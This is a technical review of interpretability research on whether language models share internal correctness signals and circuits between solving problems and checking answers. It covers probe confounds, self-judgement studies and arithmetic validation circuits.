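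Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so a probe could not separate right from wrong conclusions by detecting the model's answer. Detecting hard premises would not help either, because each set of premises came with one right and one wrong conclusion. Yet a probe trained on 29 argument patterns and tested on the thirtieth, with each pattern held out in turn, had an AUROC of 0.964.

The researchers then computed the margin, which is the model's next-token score for YES minus its score for NO. The margin was always positive, so the model always answered YES, but it was usually larger for true conclusions (AUROC 0.887). Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the model's output scores. Requiring a larger margin before counting the answer as YES raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins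 down to centre on zero.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written verdict | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. In both models, the probe added only about 0.01 to the margin. But on the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged, the probe was right 63% of the time, while a probe that only read the model's verdict would have been wrong on all of them.

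A constant output still leaves cues in the input. When Villuri and colleagues left out the premises, a probe on the 0.6-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. Many foils were negated sentences, which can sound implausible on their own. For foils that used the same words in different roles, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so it was detecting something about whether the conclusion followed.

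Their maze task removes the remaining cue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Every false position is the true end point of some other path, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe without the path scored exactly 0.500. With the path, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.704 for two or three moves and 0.581 for four to six, while the margin scored 0.587 and 0.538. This is the cleanest evidence here that hidden states carry a correctness signal during checking, though the signal is modest and comes from one very small model. The probe may detect only a rough match, such as whether the stated position is on the correct side of the origin, but even that requires comparing the statement with the path.

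### Two answers to the same question

Kirin asked the corresponding question about solving, using Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model solved synthetic logic puzzles in which a few facts and rules make a statement true, false or undetermined. Kirin first read the hidden states just before the line that gives the final answer, but 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The later tests therefore used only the first 48 tokens and left out answers that stated a conclusion within them.

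On 599 puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own tokens, scored only 0.515. Most of this gap disappeared when the baseline also accounted for difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin combined confidence with six facts about each question, such as the length of the proof and the number of rules. This baseline scored 0.681 and the probe scored 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero.

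The more informative test compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, so puzzle difficulty cannot explain the result. In 73 such pairs from 43 puzzles not used in training, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

The signal may still not be about correctness. Kirin found that wrong answers usually reached their conclusion sooner. Across all 237 pairs in the second set, the probe chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer did so, but only 52% otherwise, so it may be detecting how early an answer reaches its conclusion. A simple classifier that counted words and word fragments in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe on the 73 pairs, choosing correctly 75% of the time.

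The result has not carried over elsewhere either. The probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs on a related version of the model. Both intervals include chance, though a modest signal is still possible in each case.

A text classifier's success weakens the case that models solve and check with the same internal signal. If a solution shows signs of haste, a model checking it can pick them up by reading, whether or not it uses any feature that was active when the solution was written. The model could still have an internal signal, since the hidden states produce the text and both could contain the same information.

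### What a probe must pass before it can show sharing

These results suggest a set of controls for any claim that solving and checking share a correctness signal.

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | The probe detects easy questions |
| Train a classifier on the visible text that the probe's hidden states cover | The probe detects length, format or haste |
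| Compare the probe with the model's own output scores | The probe finds only what the output already contains |
| Label answers by an exact test, and separate wrong answers from unfinished ones | The labels contain the cue |
| In checking, show the answer without the question | The probe detects answers that sound implausible |
| Keep all answers to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data | The probe recognises questions it was trained on |

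Comparing answers to the same question matters most when testing whether solving and checking share a correctness signal, because difficulty is present in both activities. The probe in the opening example was trained during solving and detects only that question A is easier than question B. If the model then checks the same 20 answers and its hidden states still encode which question is easier, the unchanged probe will again score 0.90. This transfer would look like a shared correctness signal, even though the probe cannot judge whether any individual answer is correct in either activity.

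Steering could mislead in a similar way. Pushing the hidden states towards "this is easy" might make a model finish its own solutions sooner and accept more of the answers it checks. This would change both solving and checking without making the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers can expose a difficulty cue by having the model check equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question. With five of each per question, there are again 100 pairs. The probe correctly ranks the 25 pairs with a right answer to A and a wrong answer to B, and misranks the 25 with a wrong answer to A and a right answer to B. The other 50 are ties because both answers belong to the same question, so the probe's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.50. A probe that detects whether the answers are right would keep its score.

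## Does a model judge its answer with the same signal that produced it?

Researchers can test this by recording a model's hidden states twice for the same answer, once while the model writes it and once while the model judges it. Campos and colleagues did this for computer programs, using Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, open models with about 30 and 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem, then read each one and answered Yes or No to whether it was correct.

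### Writing a program and judging it

The problems came from BigCodeBench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. gpt-oss-20b normally reasons before it answers, but the researchers made it give its verdict immediately. Both models' verdicts therefore came from a single hidden state at the end of the judging prompt.

The models judged their own programs poorly. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right programs they accepted and the share of wrong programs they rejected, ranged from 57% to 74%. Accepting every program would score 50%. Qwen3-Coder accepted too many of its programs (72% on BigCodeBench, where only 40% passed the tests), while gpt-oss accepted too few (45% on LiveCodeBench, where 80% passed). Letting gpt-oss reason before its verdict, which took about 1,100 tokens per program, raised its balanced accuracy from 62% to 68% on a sample of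 498 programs.

Because the verdicts were so often wrong, the researchers could study program correctness and verdict correctness separately. They trained probes for program correctness at three positions, using contest problems in Python, C++ and Java. The table gives the AUROC over all programs and over pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same problem.

| Hidden state | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
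|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |
| End of the program, while writing | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| End of the problem, before writing | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |

The probes on the writing states did at least as well as those on the judging states. For Qwen3-Coder, however, a probe that read the hidden state before the model had written any code did equally well over all programs. Most of what these probes detect is therefore which problems Qwen3-Coder tends to fail. (The same-problem scores in the bottom row should be exactly 0.5, as for any probe that reads only the prompt. The small differences presumably come from rounding.)

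The results for gpt-oss are more informative. Probes on its internal states distinguished right from wrong programs for the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.78 when the model was writing and 0.77 when it was judging. Both sets of states therefore carry information about the individual program. This information was partly specific to the programming language, since the AUROCs fell to 0.62 and 0.61 for probes trained on one language and tested on another.

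Asking a model to judge its program therefore seems to add little information that a linear probe can read. But similar scores don't show that the signal is the same. Campos and colleagues trained a separate probe at each position, and the probes could use different directions or succeed on different programs. They don't report whether a probe trained on the writing states also works on the judging states, so their results pass only the weakest test for a shared signal.

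The verdicts also used only part of the information about correctness in the hidden states behind them. On the contest problems in three languages, the probability gpt-oss gave to Yes predicted whether a program was correct with an AUROC of 0.70, while a probe on the hidden state that produced this probability reached 0.86. Some of the gap may reflect problem difficulty, because the probe can learn which problems the model fails, while the researchers never trained the model's verdict to use that information.

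Probes trained on LiveCodeBench transferred to BigCodeBench better for program correctness than for verdict correctness. On BigCodeBench, the program-correctness probes had AUROCs of 0.66 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.58 for gpt-oss, while the verdict-correctness probes fell to 0.48 for both models, which is no better than chance. A likely reason is that difficulty looks similar on both benchmarks, but the judges' biases differ. Qwen3-Coder accepted about the right share of programs on LiveCodeBench but far too many on BigCodeBench, so its Yes verdicts were much less reliable there.

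### A subspace that controls the verdict

Campos and colleagues also looked for the part of the hidden state that determines the verdict. They used distributed alignment search to learn a subspace of six directions. Copying the values along these directions from one run of the model into another can make the second run produce the first run's output.

The method works on pairs of judging runs, a base and a source. At a chosen layer, it replaces the part of the base's hidden state that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the source's, and then lets the remaining layers run:

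new state = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers and the subspace contained only the first. With a base of (3, 8) and a source of (−2, 5), the new state would be (−2, 8).

The language model stays fixed while training adjusts the directions until the altered base run outputs the model's verdict on the source program. If the model outputs Yes for the base program and No for the source program, the altered run should output No. If the verdicts already agree, the swap should leave the verdict unchanged. The share of new pairs on which this works measures how fully the subspace controls the verdict.

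The idea of using such subspaces to predict correctness comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues' *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They found that, on language tasks, features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour predicted correctness most reliably on unfamiliar inputs. Campos and colleagues applied this idea to verdicts on code. They trained a probe to read Yes or No from the six coordinates and treated a clear reading as a sign that the verdict was right.

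For Qwen3-Coder, the probe predicted verdict correctness fairly well when the programming language changed, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, against 0.48 to 0.61 for random subspaces of the same size. For gpt-oss, a subspace that controlled the verdict did not necessarily predict whether it was correct. At layers 17 to 21, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but the AUROC for verdict correctness was only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than for random subspaces. At layers 11 and 13, swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, yet the AUROC was higher, at 0.56 to 0.68.

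The training procedure helps explain this, because it uses only programs that the model judged correctly. On those programs the verdict always matches the truth, so the search succeeds once it finds whatever determines the model's output. By layer 17, gpt-oss may have already settled on Yes or No, just as firmly when it is wrong as when it is right.

A successful swap thus shows that a subspace controls checking, but not that it carries information about correctness. It also doesn't show whether the subspace affects solving, because the researchers swapped hidden states only while the models were judging. To show that the same subspace controls both, they would have had to alter it while the models wrote programs and find that the number of programs that passed changed.

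### First-order and second-order confidence

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that models assess their answers with a signal partly separate from the one that produced them. They borrow the distinction between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence from research on human and animal decisions. Suppose a person judges whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In a first-order account, the evidence that led the person to say "left" also determines their confidence in that choice. In a second-order account, another process assesses the choice using partly different information, so it can conclude that the choice was wrong.

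The researchers take a language model's first-order signal to be the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. If the model always writes the most probable token, this signal favours its answer. They infer that a purely first-order system could not detect its own errors.

That inference is too strong, because even the most probable token can have a low probability, which is a reason to doubt it. In the DeepMind experiments, the token probabilities of Gemma 3 27B distinguished its right trivia answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the 0.74 for its stated confidence. A first-order system could therefore flag doubtful answers, though it could not prefer a different one. Experiments are needed to show whether models' verdicts follow token probabilities.

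*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* describes such an experiment, with Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 TriviaQA questions. The model first answered each question in a few words, without reasoning, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then received the question and its answer in a new prompt and judged whether the answer was correct. Finally, it gave a second answer. It answered 75.5% of the questions correctly on the first attempt. When checking, it accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

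The researchers studied the hidden state at the line break just after the answer in the checking prompt, which they call the post-answer newline. This state can depend on the question and the answer but not on the instruction to check, which comes later. They trained a probe on it, at layer 30 of 62, to predict the model's verdict. The table shows how well three measures predicted which of the model's 1,764 wrong answers it would accept.

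| Measure | AUROC for the verdict, wrong answers only |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.481 |
| Stated confidence | 0.737 |
| Probe at the newline | 0.958 |

The token probabilities didn't help predict the model's verdicts on wrong answers, so those verdicts can't have depended simply on how probable the answers were. The probe's success also shows that the verdicts were largely predictable before the model processed the request for them.

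To test whether the model uses the hidden state at the newline, the researchers first removed the information about which answer it was checking by replacing the vectors of the answer's tokens with averages. They used d′ to measure how well the model told right answers from wrong ones; d′ is zero if it accepts both equally often. Replacing the vectors lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. The researchers then restored one original hidden state at a time.

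- Restoring the newline at layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, about 74% of the way.
- Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 brought it back completely, as did restoring the last token of the prompt at layer 35.
- Restoring the token after the newline had no effect at any layer, although probes could predict the verdict from that token too.

However, the newline was not necessary, since replacing only its hidden state with an average had almost no effect. Doing the same to the last token of the answer at layer 27 lowered d′ from about 1.2 to 0.82, and doing it to both tokens lowered it to 0.31. The researchers conclude that the two positions carry the same assessment, so one can partly substitute for the other. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B.

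### Separate places or separate features?

Restoring the newline's hidden state could also work because it brings back information about what the answer was, which the averaging had removed. Later layers might use that information to assess the answer from scratch.

In an earlier study of stated confidence, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) swapped the hidden state at the newline between a question on which Gemma 3 27B was confident and one on which it was not. The stated confidence moved towards that of the question the hidden state came from. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused no such shift. These results are hard to explain if the newline carries only the content of the answer.

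They also blocked attention between positions to see where the confidence came from. Preventing the position that states the confidence from attending to the question and the answer had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, preventing it from attending to the newline changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for the irrelevant token. With a longer prompt, blocking the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the many tokens in between.

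Their most direct evidence for a separate signal comes from the last token before the answer. The final hidden state at this token determines the probabilities for the first word of the answer, so a first-order signal should be present there. Steering this state, restoring it or replacing it with an average did not change the stated confidence, but the same interventions at the newline did. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the newline explained 38%.

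These experiments show that the model does not simply read its confidence from the hidden state that started the answer. But they test positions in the text, so they don't establish whether solving and checking use the same features. A transformer applies the same weights at every position. When a model reads "Paris" after a question about the capital of France, its layers may retrieve the same stored fact that led it to write "Paris" and compare the answer with it. Solving and checking would then share a feature, even though changing the earlier hidden state would not affect the later confidence. In these experiments, the answer was already fixed in the prompt, so the model could reassess it without using the earlier state.

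The DeepMind researchers also had Gemma check wrong answers that another model had written for 1,929 of the trivia questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the on-topic but clearly wrong ones, and 2% of the unrelated ones. A newline probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers predicted its verdicts on the clearly wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84. So the signal does not depend on Gemma having produced the answer, which fits the idea that the signal reflects how well an answer matches a question.

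On the same questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. This rate can't be fairly compared with the rate for the other wrong answers, because Gemma's own wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, while the others cover the whole set, including many questions to which it knew the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that whatever led Gemma to write a wrong answer also made the answer look right afterwards, which would be a form of sharing.

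### The verdict or the truth?

The newline probe learned to predict the model's verdict rather than whether the answer was right. Across all the questions, its score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, measured by how much more probable "Y" was than "N", but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The AUROC of 0.958 can't measure truth detection, because it covers only wrong answers.

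Probes trained to predict whether answers are actually correct can have the same problem. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and answer questions about film actors. Lu recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer before asking the model, in a separate prompt, whether the answer was correct. Each question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so a probe could not succeed by detecting easy questions. Lu kept only the answers that the model judged with fair certainty.

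Lu subtracted the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right answers in one subject, then tested the resulting direction on answers in the other subject that the model had misjudged. A direction that tracked the truth would score right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight tests, the direction tended to do the opposite, scoring the wrong answer higher in 57% to 87% of the pairs, although Lu had not used the model's verdicts to find it.

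Lu then estimated a truth direction while holding the verdict constant, and a verdict direction while holding the truth constant. Across subjects, the verdict direction predicted verdicts with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The truth direction predicted the truth with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than chance.

A simple calculation based on Lu's model of the hidden states shows how the truth direction can come out reversed. Let t be the shift in the hidden state that goes with a right answer, and j the shift that goes with an endorsed one. Leaving out a term common to both groups, right answers that the model rejected lie at t − j, and wrong answers that it endorsed lie at j − t. Their positions along the truth direction t are:

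right but rejected: (t − j)·t = |t|² − t·j

wrong but endorsed: (j − t)·t = t·j − |t|²

The right answers score higher only if |t|² is greater than t·j. If the two directions were perpendicular, t·j would be zero and the truth direction would work. The order reverses only if t points partly the same way as j and the verdict's shift is large enough. This calculation applies most directly to tests within a single subject, and Lu found scores below 0.5 in seven of eight of those too. The results therefore suggest that the truth and verdict signals overlap and that the verdict signal is stronger.

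The choice of test cases also matters. Suppose a model has a single, imperfect estimate of whether its answer is right, and says Yes whenever the estimate is above a threshold. Its verdict is then wrong exactly when the estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold, so any probe that reads the estimate will follow the verdict in those cases, even if the estimate is generally a good guide to the truth. Lu's results therefore show only that these probes did not find a second, more accurate signal that the verdict left out, not that correctness probes are useless. Such a signal may exist elsewhere, since the probe that Villuri, Shaik and Doboli trained on Qwen3-4B was right about 63% of the conclusions that the model misjudged.

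In Lu's results, the verdict direction predicted the model's later verdict on new questions, even though the hidden states came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it. Much of what looks like a correctness signal at the end of solving may therefore be an early form of the verdict.

### Why a cosine near zero shows little

The DeepMind researchers also argue that the newline signal is independent of how well the model knows the topic. They used 20 sampled answers per question to estimate P(IK), the chance that Gemma knows the answer, and trained a probe to predict it from the newline at layer 30. The cosine similarity between this probe's direction and the verdict probe's direction was 0.007, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The researchers conclude that the probes pick up independent information and that the newline signal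 is not a stand-in for difficulty.

But chance alone would give a value this small. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Gemma's hidden states have 5,376 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014, twice the observed value.

A cosine near zero between two probes' directions doesn't show that the probes use different information. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and that across answers a varies by about 10 and b by only 0.1. One probe computes a + b and the other computes a − b. Their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, so the cosine is 0. But the two probes give almost identical scores because b varies so little.

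Real hidden states have a similar imbalance. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their data from Llama-3.3-70B effectively vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The thousands of other dimensions barely affect a probe's scores but can still push the cosine towards zero. The researchers therefore weight each dimension by how much the data vary along it:

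weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which gives how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the example above, the ordinary cosine is 0 and the weighted cosine is above 0.999.

The weighted cosine also predicts much better than the ordinary cosine whether a probe will work on a new task. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested this in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, using three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and 24 datasets. They compared each probe with one trained directly on the new task. The weighted cosine between the two probes explained more than 93% of the variation in the original probe's AUROC on the new task in every setting, while the ordinary cosine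 explained between 6% and 72%.

They also proved why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Suppose that half the answers are right and that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Let s be the distance between the averages of the two curves, divided by their typical spread. If a probe trained on the new task separates the classes well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)  and  weighted cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

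where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both rise with s and level off in much the same way, so a plot of one against the other is nearly straight. The rule is less accurate when the comparison probe is a simple difference of averages, like the directions in several of the studies above.

In another example, from the DeepMind paper, the verdict probe trained on the sentence task predicted trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.93, although its cosine similarity with the probe trained on trivia was only 0.13. That similarity is well above chance, but it hardly suggests that one probe would work almost as well as the other.

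A regression in the same paper is better evidence that the newline signal reflects more than difficulty. The researchers used P(IK), stated confidence, the verdict and the token probabilities to predict whether Gemma would change its answer, and got an AUROC of 0.919. Adding the newline probe's score raised it to 0.958. The newline therefore contains information that those measures lack. Some of that information may still reflect difficulty, because an estimate of P(IK) from 20 samples is imprecise.

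Evidence against a shared signal needs the same caution. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that correctness probes from different tasks have little similarity and fail to transfer. The failed transfer is stronger evidence than the low similarity because it tests how the probes perform. But as Ying and colleagues point out, it doesn't rule out a common signal. Transfer is therefore good evidence of sharing when it succeeds and difficulty can't explain the success, but only weak evidence against sharing when it fails.

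### A signal that comes after the answer

A checking signal computed after an answer cannot improve that answer, because a language model writes from left to right and a hidden state can affect only later tokens. Even a perfect signal at the newline after Gemma's first trivia answers, or at the end of Qwen3-Coder's programs, would not have made those answers or programs any better.

Judging its first answer can, however, help a model with a second attempt. When Gemma answered the trivia questions again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted, and about a third of these changes produced a right answer. Gemma could read its own verdict in the prompt for the second attempt, so this result does not require a shared feature. A newline probe predicted which changes would succeed, but only weakly, with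 an AUROC of 0.61.

During a long chain of thought, a model could assess its work at many points in time to change course. What it computes just after an intermediate answer can influence whether it continues, rechecks its work or tries another route. The DeepMind researchers suggest that reasoning models have learned to use the newline signal in this way, but they did not test this. Kumaran and colleagues did study one reasoning model, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small. Moving hidden states at the newline after its final answer changed its stated confidence, but replacing them with an average did not disrupt that confidence, apparently because tokens throughout the chain of thought also carried information about it. That information would be available early enough to guide the reasoning, but these experiments have not shown that the model uses it for that purpose.

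A model can also assess an answer before giving it if the candidates are in the prompt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four options. Linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in the probability of the chosen option and 39% of the variation in the confidence the model stated later. These two measures were only partly related, and the hidden state predicted each measure much better than the other measure did. Here, the state that produces the answer also contains much of the later assessment, which counts against a complete separation of solving and checking, at least when the model can compare the options before it chooses.

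In the same study, steering Gemma toward higher confidence made it answer more often, with no sign that it chose better among the options. The researchers added a fifth option that let Gemma decline to answer. As they steered it from low to high confidence, the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, and its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, probably because it attempted harder questions. The direction they used may represent a preference for answering rather than confidence in general, because they found it by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to declining with questions on which it barely did.

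A checking signal that appears only after the model has written an answer can't improve that answer, but it could still improve later ones through training. Training a model to give better verdicts changes its weights, and the model also uses those weights when it writes its next answer. Its answers could therefore improve if solving depends on the same weights as checking. To find out whether it does, researchers have to trace the components that carry out each activity, as they have done for arithmetic, because hidden states at a few positions aren't enough to show this.

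## Do solving and checking run through the same circuits?

Arithmetic is well suited to studying circuits because solving and checking are both easy to define. Solving is working out 5 + 8, and checking is judging whether a solution that contains "5 + 8 = 16" is valid. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced the components behind each activity in four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. All four models add the numbers correctly every time, but they mostly accept a solution that gives 16 as the sum and then repeats it as the final answer.

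### Finding a circuit

Circuit analysis treats a model as a network of components joined by edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. The components are the feed-forward steps and the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Each head sets how strongly the current token draws on each earlier one. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the four models, has 84,715 edges at every token position, and the goal is to find the few that matter.

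The search starts from pairs of nearly identical prompts. The model shows the behaviour under study on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. Because Bertolazzi and colleagues studied error detection, their clean prompts are the ones that contain a mistake. A clean prompt might contain "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", while the corrupted version has 13 in both places. The model should call the first solution invalid and the second valid.

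Activation patching could test the edges one by one, by giving each its clean value in a corrupted run. With so many edges this takes too long, so the researchers used an approximation, edge attribution patching. It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each value inside the model:

estimated effect = (clean value − corrupted value) × sensitivity of the output

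If an edge carries a value of 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This assumes the output changes linearly with the edge's value, so the method can misjudge an edge whose effect levels off or depends on other edges.

The researchers ranked the edges by the size of their estimated effects, took the top 100, and added 20 at a time until the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. To test a circuit, one runs the model with the circuit's edges intact and gives all the others their values from the corrupted prompt. The measure is called faithfulness:

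faithfulness = 100% × (score difference in the circuit) / (score difference in the full model)

The score difference is the gap between the model's scores for the two possible verdicts. If the gap is 10 in the full model and 9.9 in the circuit, faithfulness is 99%. Bertolazzi and colleagues stopped the search when faithfulness was between 99% and 101%. They ran the search on eight wordings of the problem and kept the edges that recurred across wordings. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this left 245 edges for detecting a wrong sum and 53 for detecting a wrong final answer.

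### A check that compares digits

Most of the edges in these circuits are in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. The circuits include attention heads called consistency heads, such as head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. This head attends strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two match, and weakly when they differ. All the numbers in these solutions are between 10 and 19, so only the second digits can differ.

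Such a comparison can detect an error in a solution that gives 16 as the sum and 13 as the answer, but not in one that gives 16 for both. The models' verdicts follow this pattern. In the table, a model gets credit only if it rejects the wrong solution and accepts the right one.

| Model | Wrong sum, right final answer | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
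| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The clearest evidence comes from the mathematics model, which is almost perfect when the two numbers disagree and almost useless when they agree, as one would expect if it checks only for disagreement.

To test whether the consistency heads cause these verdicts, the researchers gave each model solutions with the same wrong number in both places. They replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from a solution in which the numbers disagreed, multiplied by 3.1 to 3.4. All four models then detected many more of the errors. The experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, but the multiplication probably exaggerates their normal effect.

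### Giving the checker the sum

Bertolazzi and colleagues found the circuits for addition in the same way. They ended each prompt at the equals sign, so the model had to supply the sum, and used different numbers in the corrupted version, such as 3 + 9. These circuits lay mostly in the higher layers. Consistent with this, probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B could read the correct sum only from the higher layers. The researchers trained these probes on solutions with the wrong number in both places. This means the model works out 13 even while it reads 16, and then accepts the 16.

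The order of the layers helps explain why. An attention head in layer 12 can read only what previous layers have computed at earlier tokens. If the correct sum first appears in layer 22, the head can't use it, even though the sum is at an earlier token.

To test this explanation, the researchers took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to the hidden state in layer 1 at the second digit. The model predicts the second digit while processing the first, so the layer-22 state should carry the 3 of 13. Adding this state puts the 3 alongside the 6 in the text, early enough for the consistency heads to compare the 3 with the final answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose from 12% to about 93%, while its accuracy on solutions with only a wrong sum hardly fell. The same kind of intervention brought large gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini,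 but only a modest one in Llama-3.2-3B.

The added state probably did not just bias the model towards answering "invalid". The accuracy measure also requires the model to accept the right solution, so such a bias would not have raised accuracy, assuming the researchers added the state to both solutions in each pair. A stricter control would add the layer-22 state from a different sum, which should make the model reject right solutions too.

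These models don't normally use their own result when they check, but the checking circuit can use it if it arrives in time. The intervention supplies the answer itself, though, not a signal of whether an answer is right. A late hidden state that is about to produce "3" may resemble the vector that the model looks up when it reads "3". If so, the intervention works much like writing the correct digit into the text, and the checking circuit compares digits as before.

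Timing may not be the whole explanation either. Qwen2.5-1.5B has several layers after layer 22, and a head there could compare the correct sum with the written one, but apparently none does this well. The differences between models are also hard to interpret. Phi-3-Mini's middle layers already contain a fair amount of information about the correct sum, and it catches the most repeated errors, which fits the timing explanation. But probes also had moderate success finding the correct sum in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which catches the fewest.

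A model can also fail to use a value that is present in its last layer. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, asked models to report a value given in a long prompt. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value, a probe on its last layer could still recover the right one 74% of the time, against 2% by chance. Having the right answer in its hidden states is evidently not enough for a model to report it or check against it.

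### Separate circuits or separate layers?

Bertolazzi and colleagues describe solving and checking as structurally dissociated, which they infer from the layers where the circuits lie. They do not report how many edges the solving and checking circuits share, only how many their two checking circuits share. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 49 of the 53 edges in the circuit for detecting a wrong final answer are also in the circuit for detecting a wrong sum.

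Their method would also have made overlap hard to find, because it counts the same connection at two token positions as two different edges. The solving prompts stop at the equals sign, while the checking circuits lie mostly at the final answer, which comes later. So a head that did the same job in solving and checking would not count as shared if it did that job at different positions. The same problem applies to the post-answer signal in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, which also comes at a later token than the one that starts the answer.

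A better test exists, but it has so far been used to answer a different question. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for arithmetic and language tasks in five models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They counted the edges that two circuits share, and also tested each task on the other task's circuit. They kept only the edges that mattered for task B, gave every other edge its value from a corrupted prompt, and measured how well the model still did task A. Two circuits may support each other's tasks even if they share few edges, and counting edges would miss this.

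Researchers found that a model used much the same circuit for a sum whether the sum was in digits or in words. But it used a different circuit when it had to spell out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 instead of calculating it. The circuit therefore depended more on the required operation than on the text. Checking a sum and solving it could also use different circuits, even if the prompts were almost identical. One could test this by running checking prompts through the solving circuit, and solving prompts through the checking circuit, after matching up the token positions.

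Any overlap between solving and checking would also need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares the most important 1% of units for sums written in digits with the most important 1% for sums written in words, in 13 models. The average overlap, as a share of all the units in either set, was 0.145 for English and 0.069 for Italian, while two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.005. Models with more overlap were also better at sums in English (a correlation of 0.75). An overlap of 0.1 between solving and checking would therefore be far from negligible.

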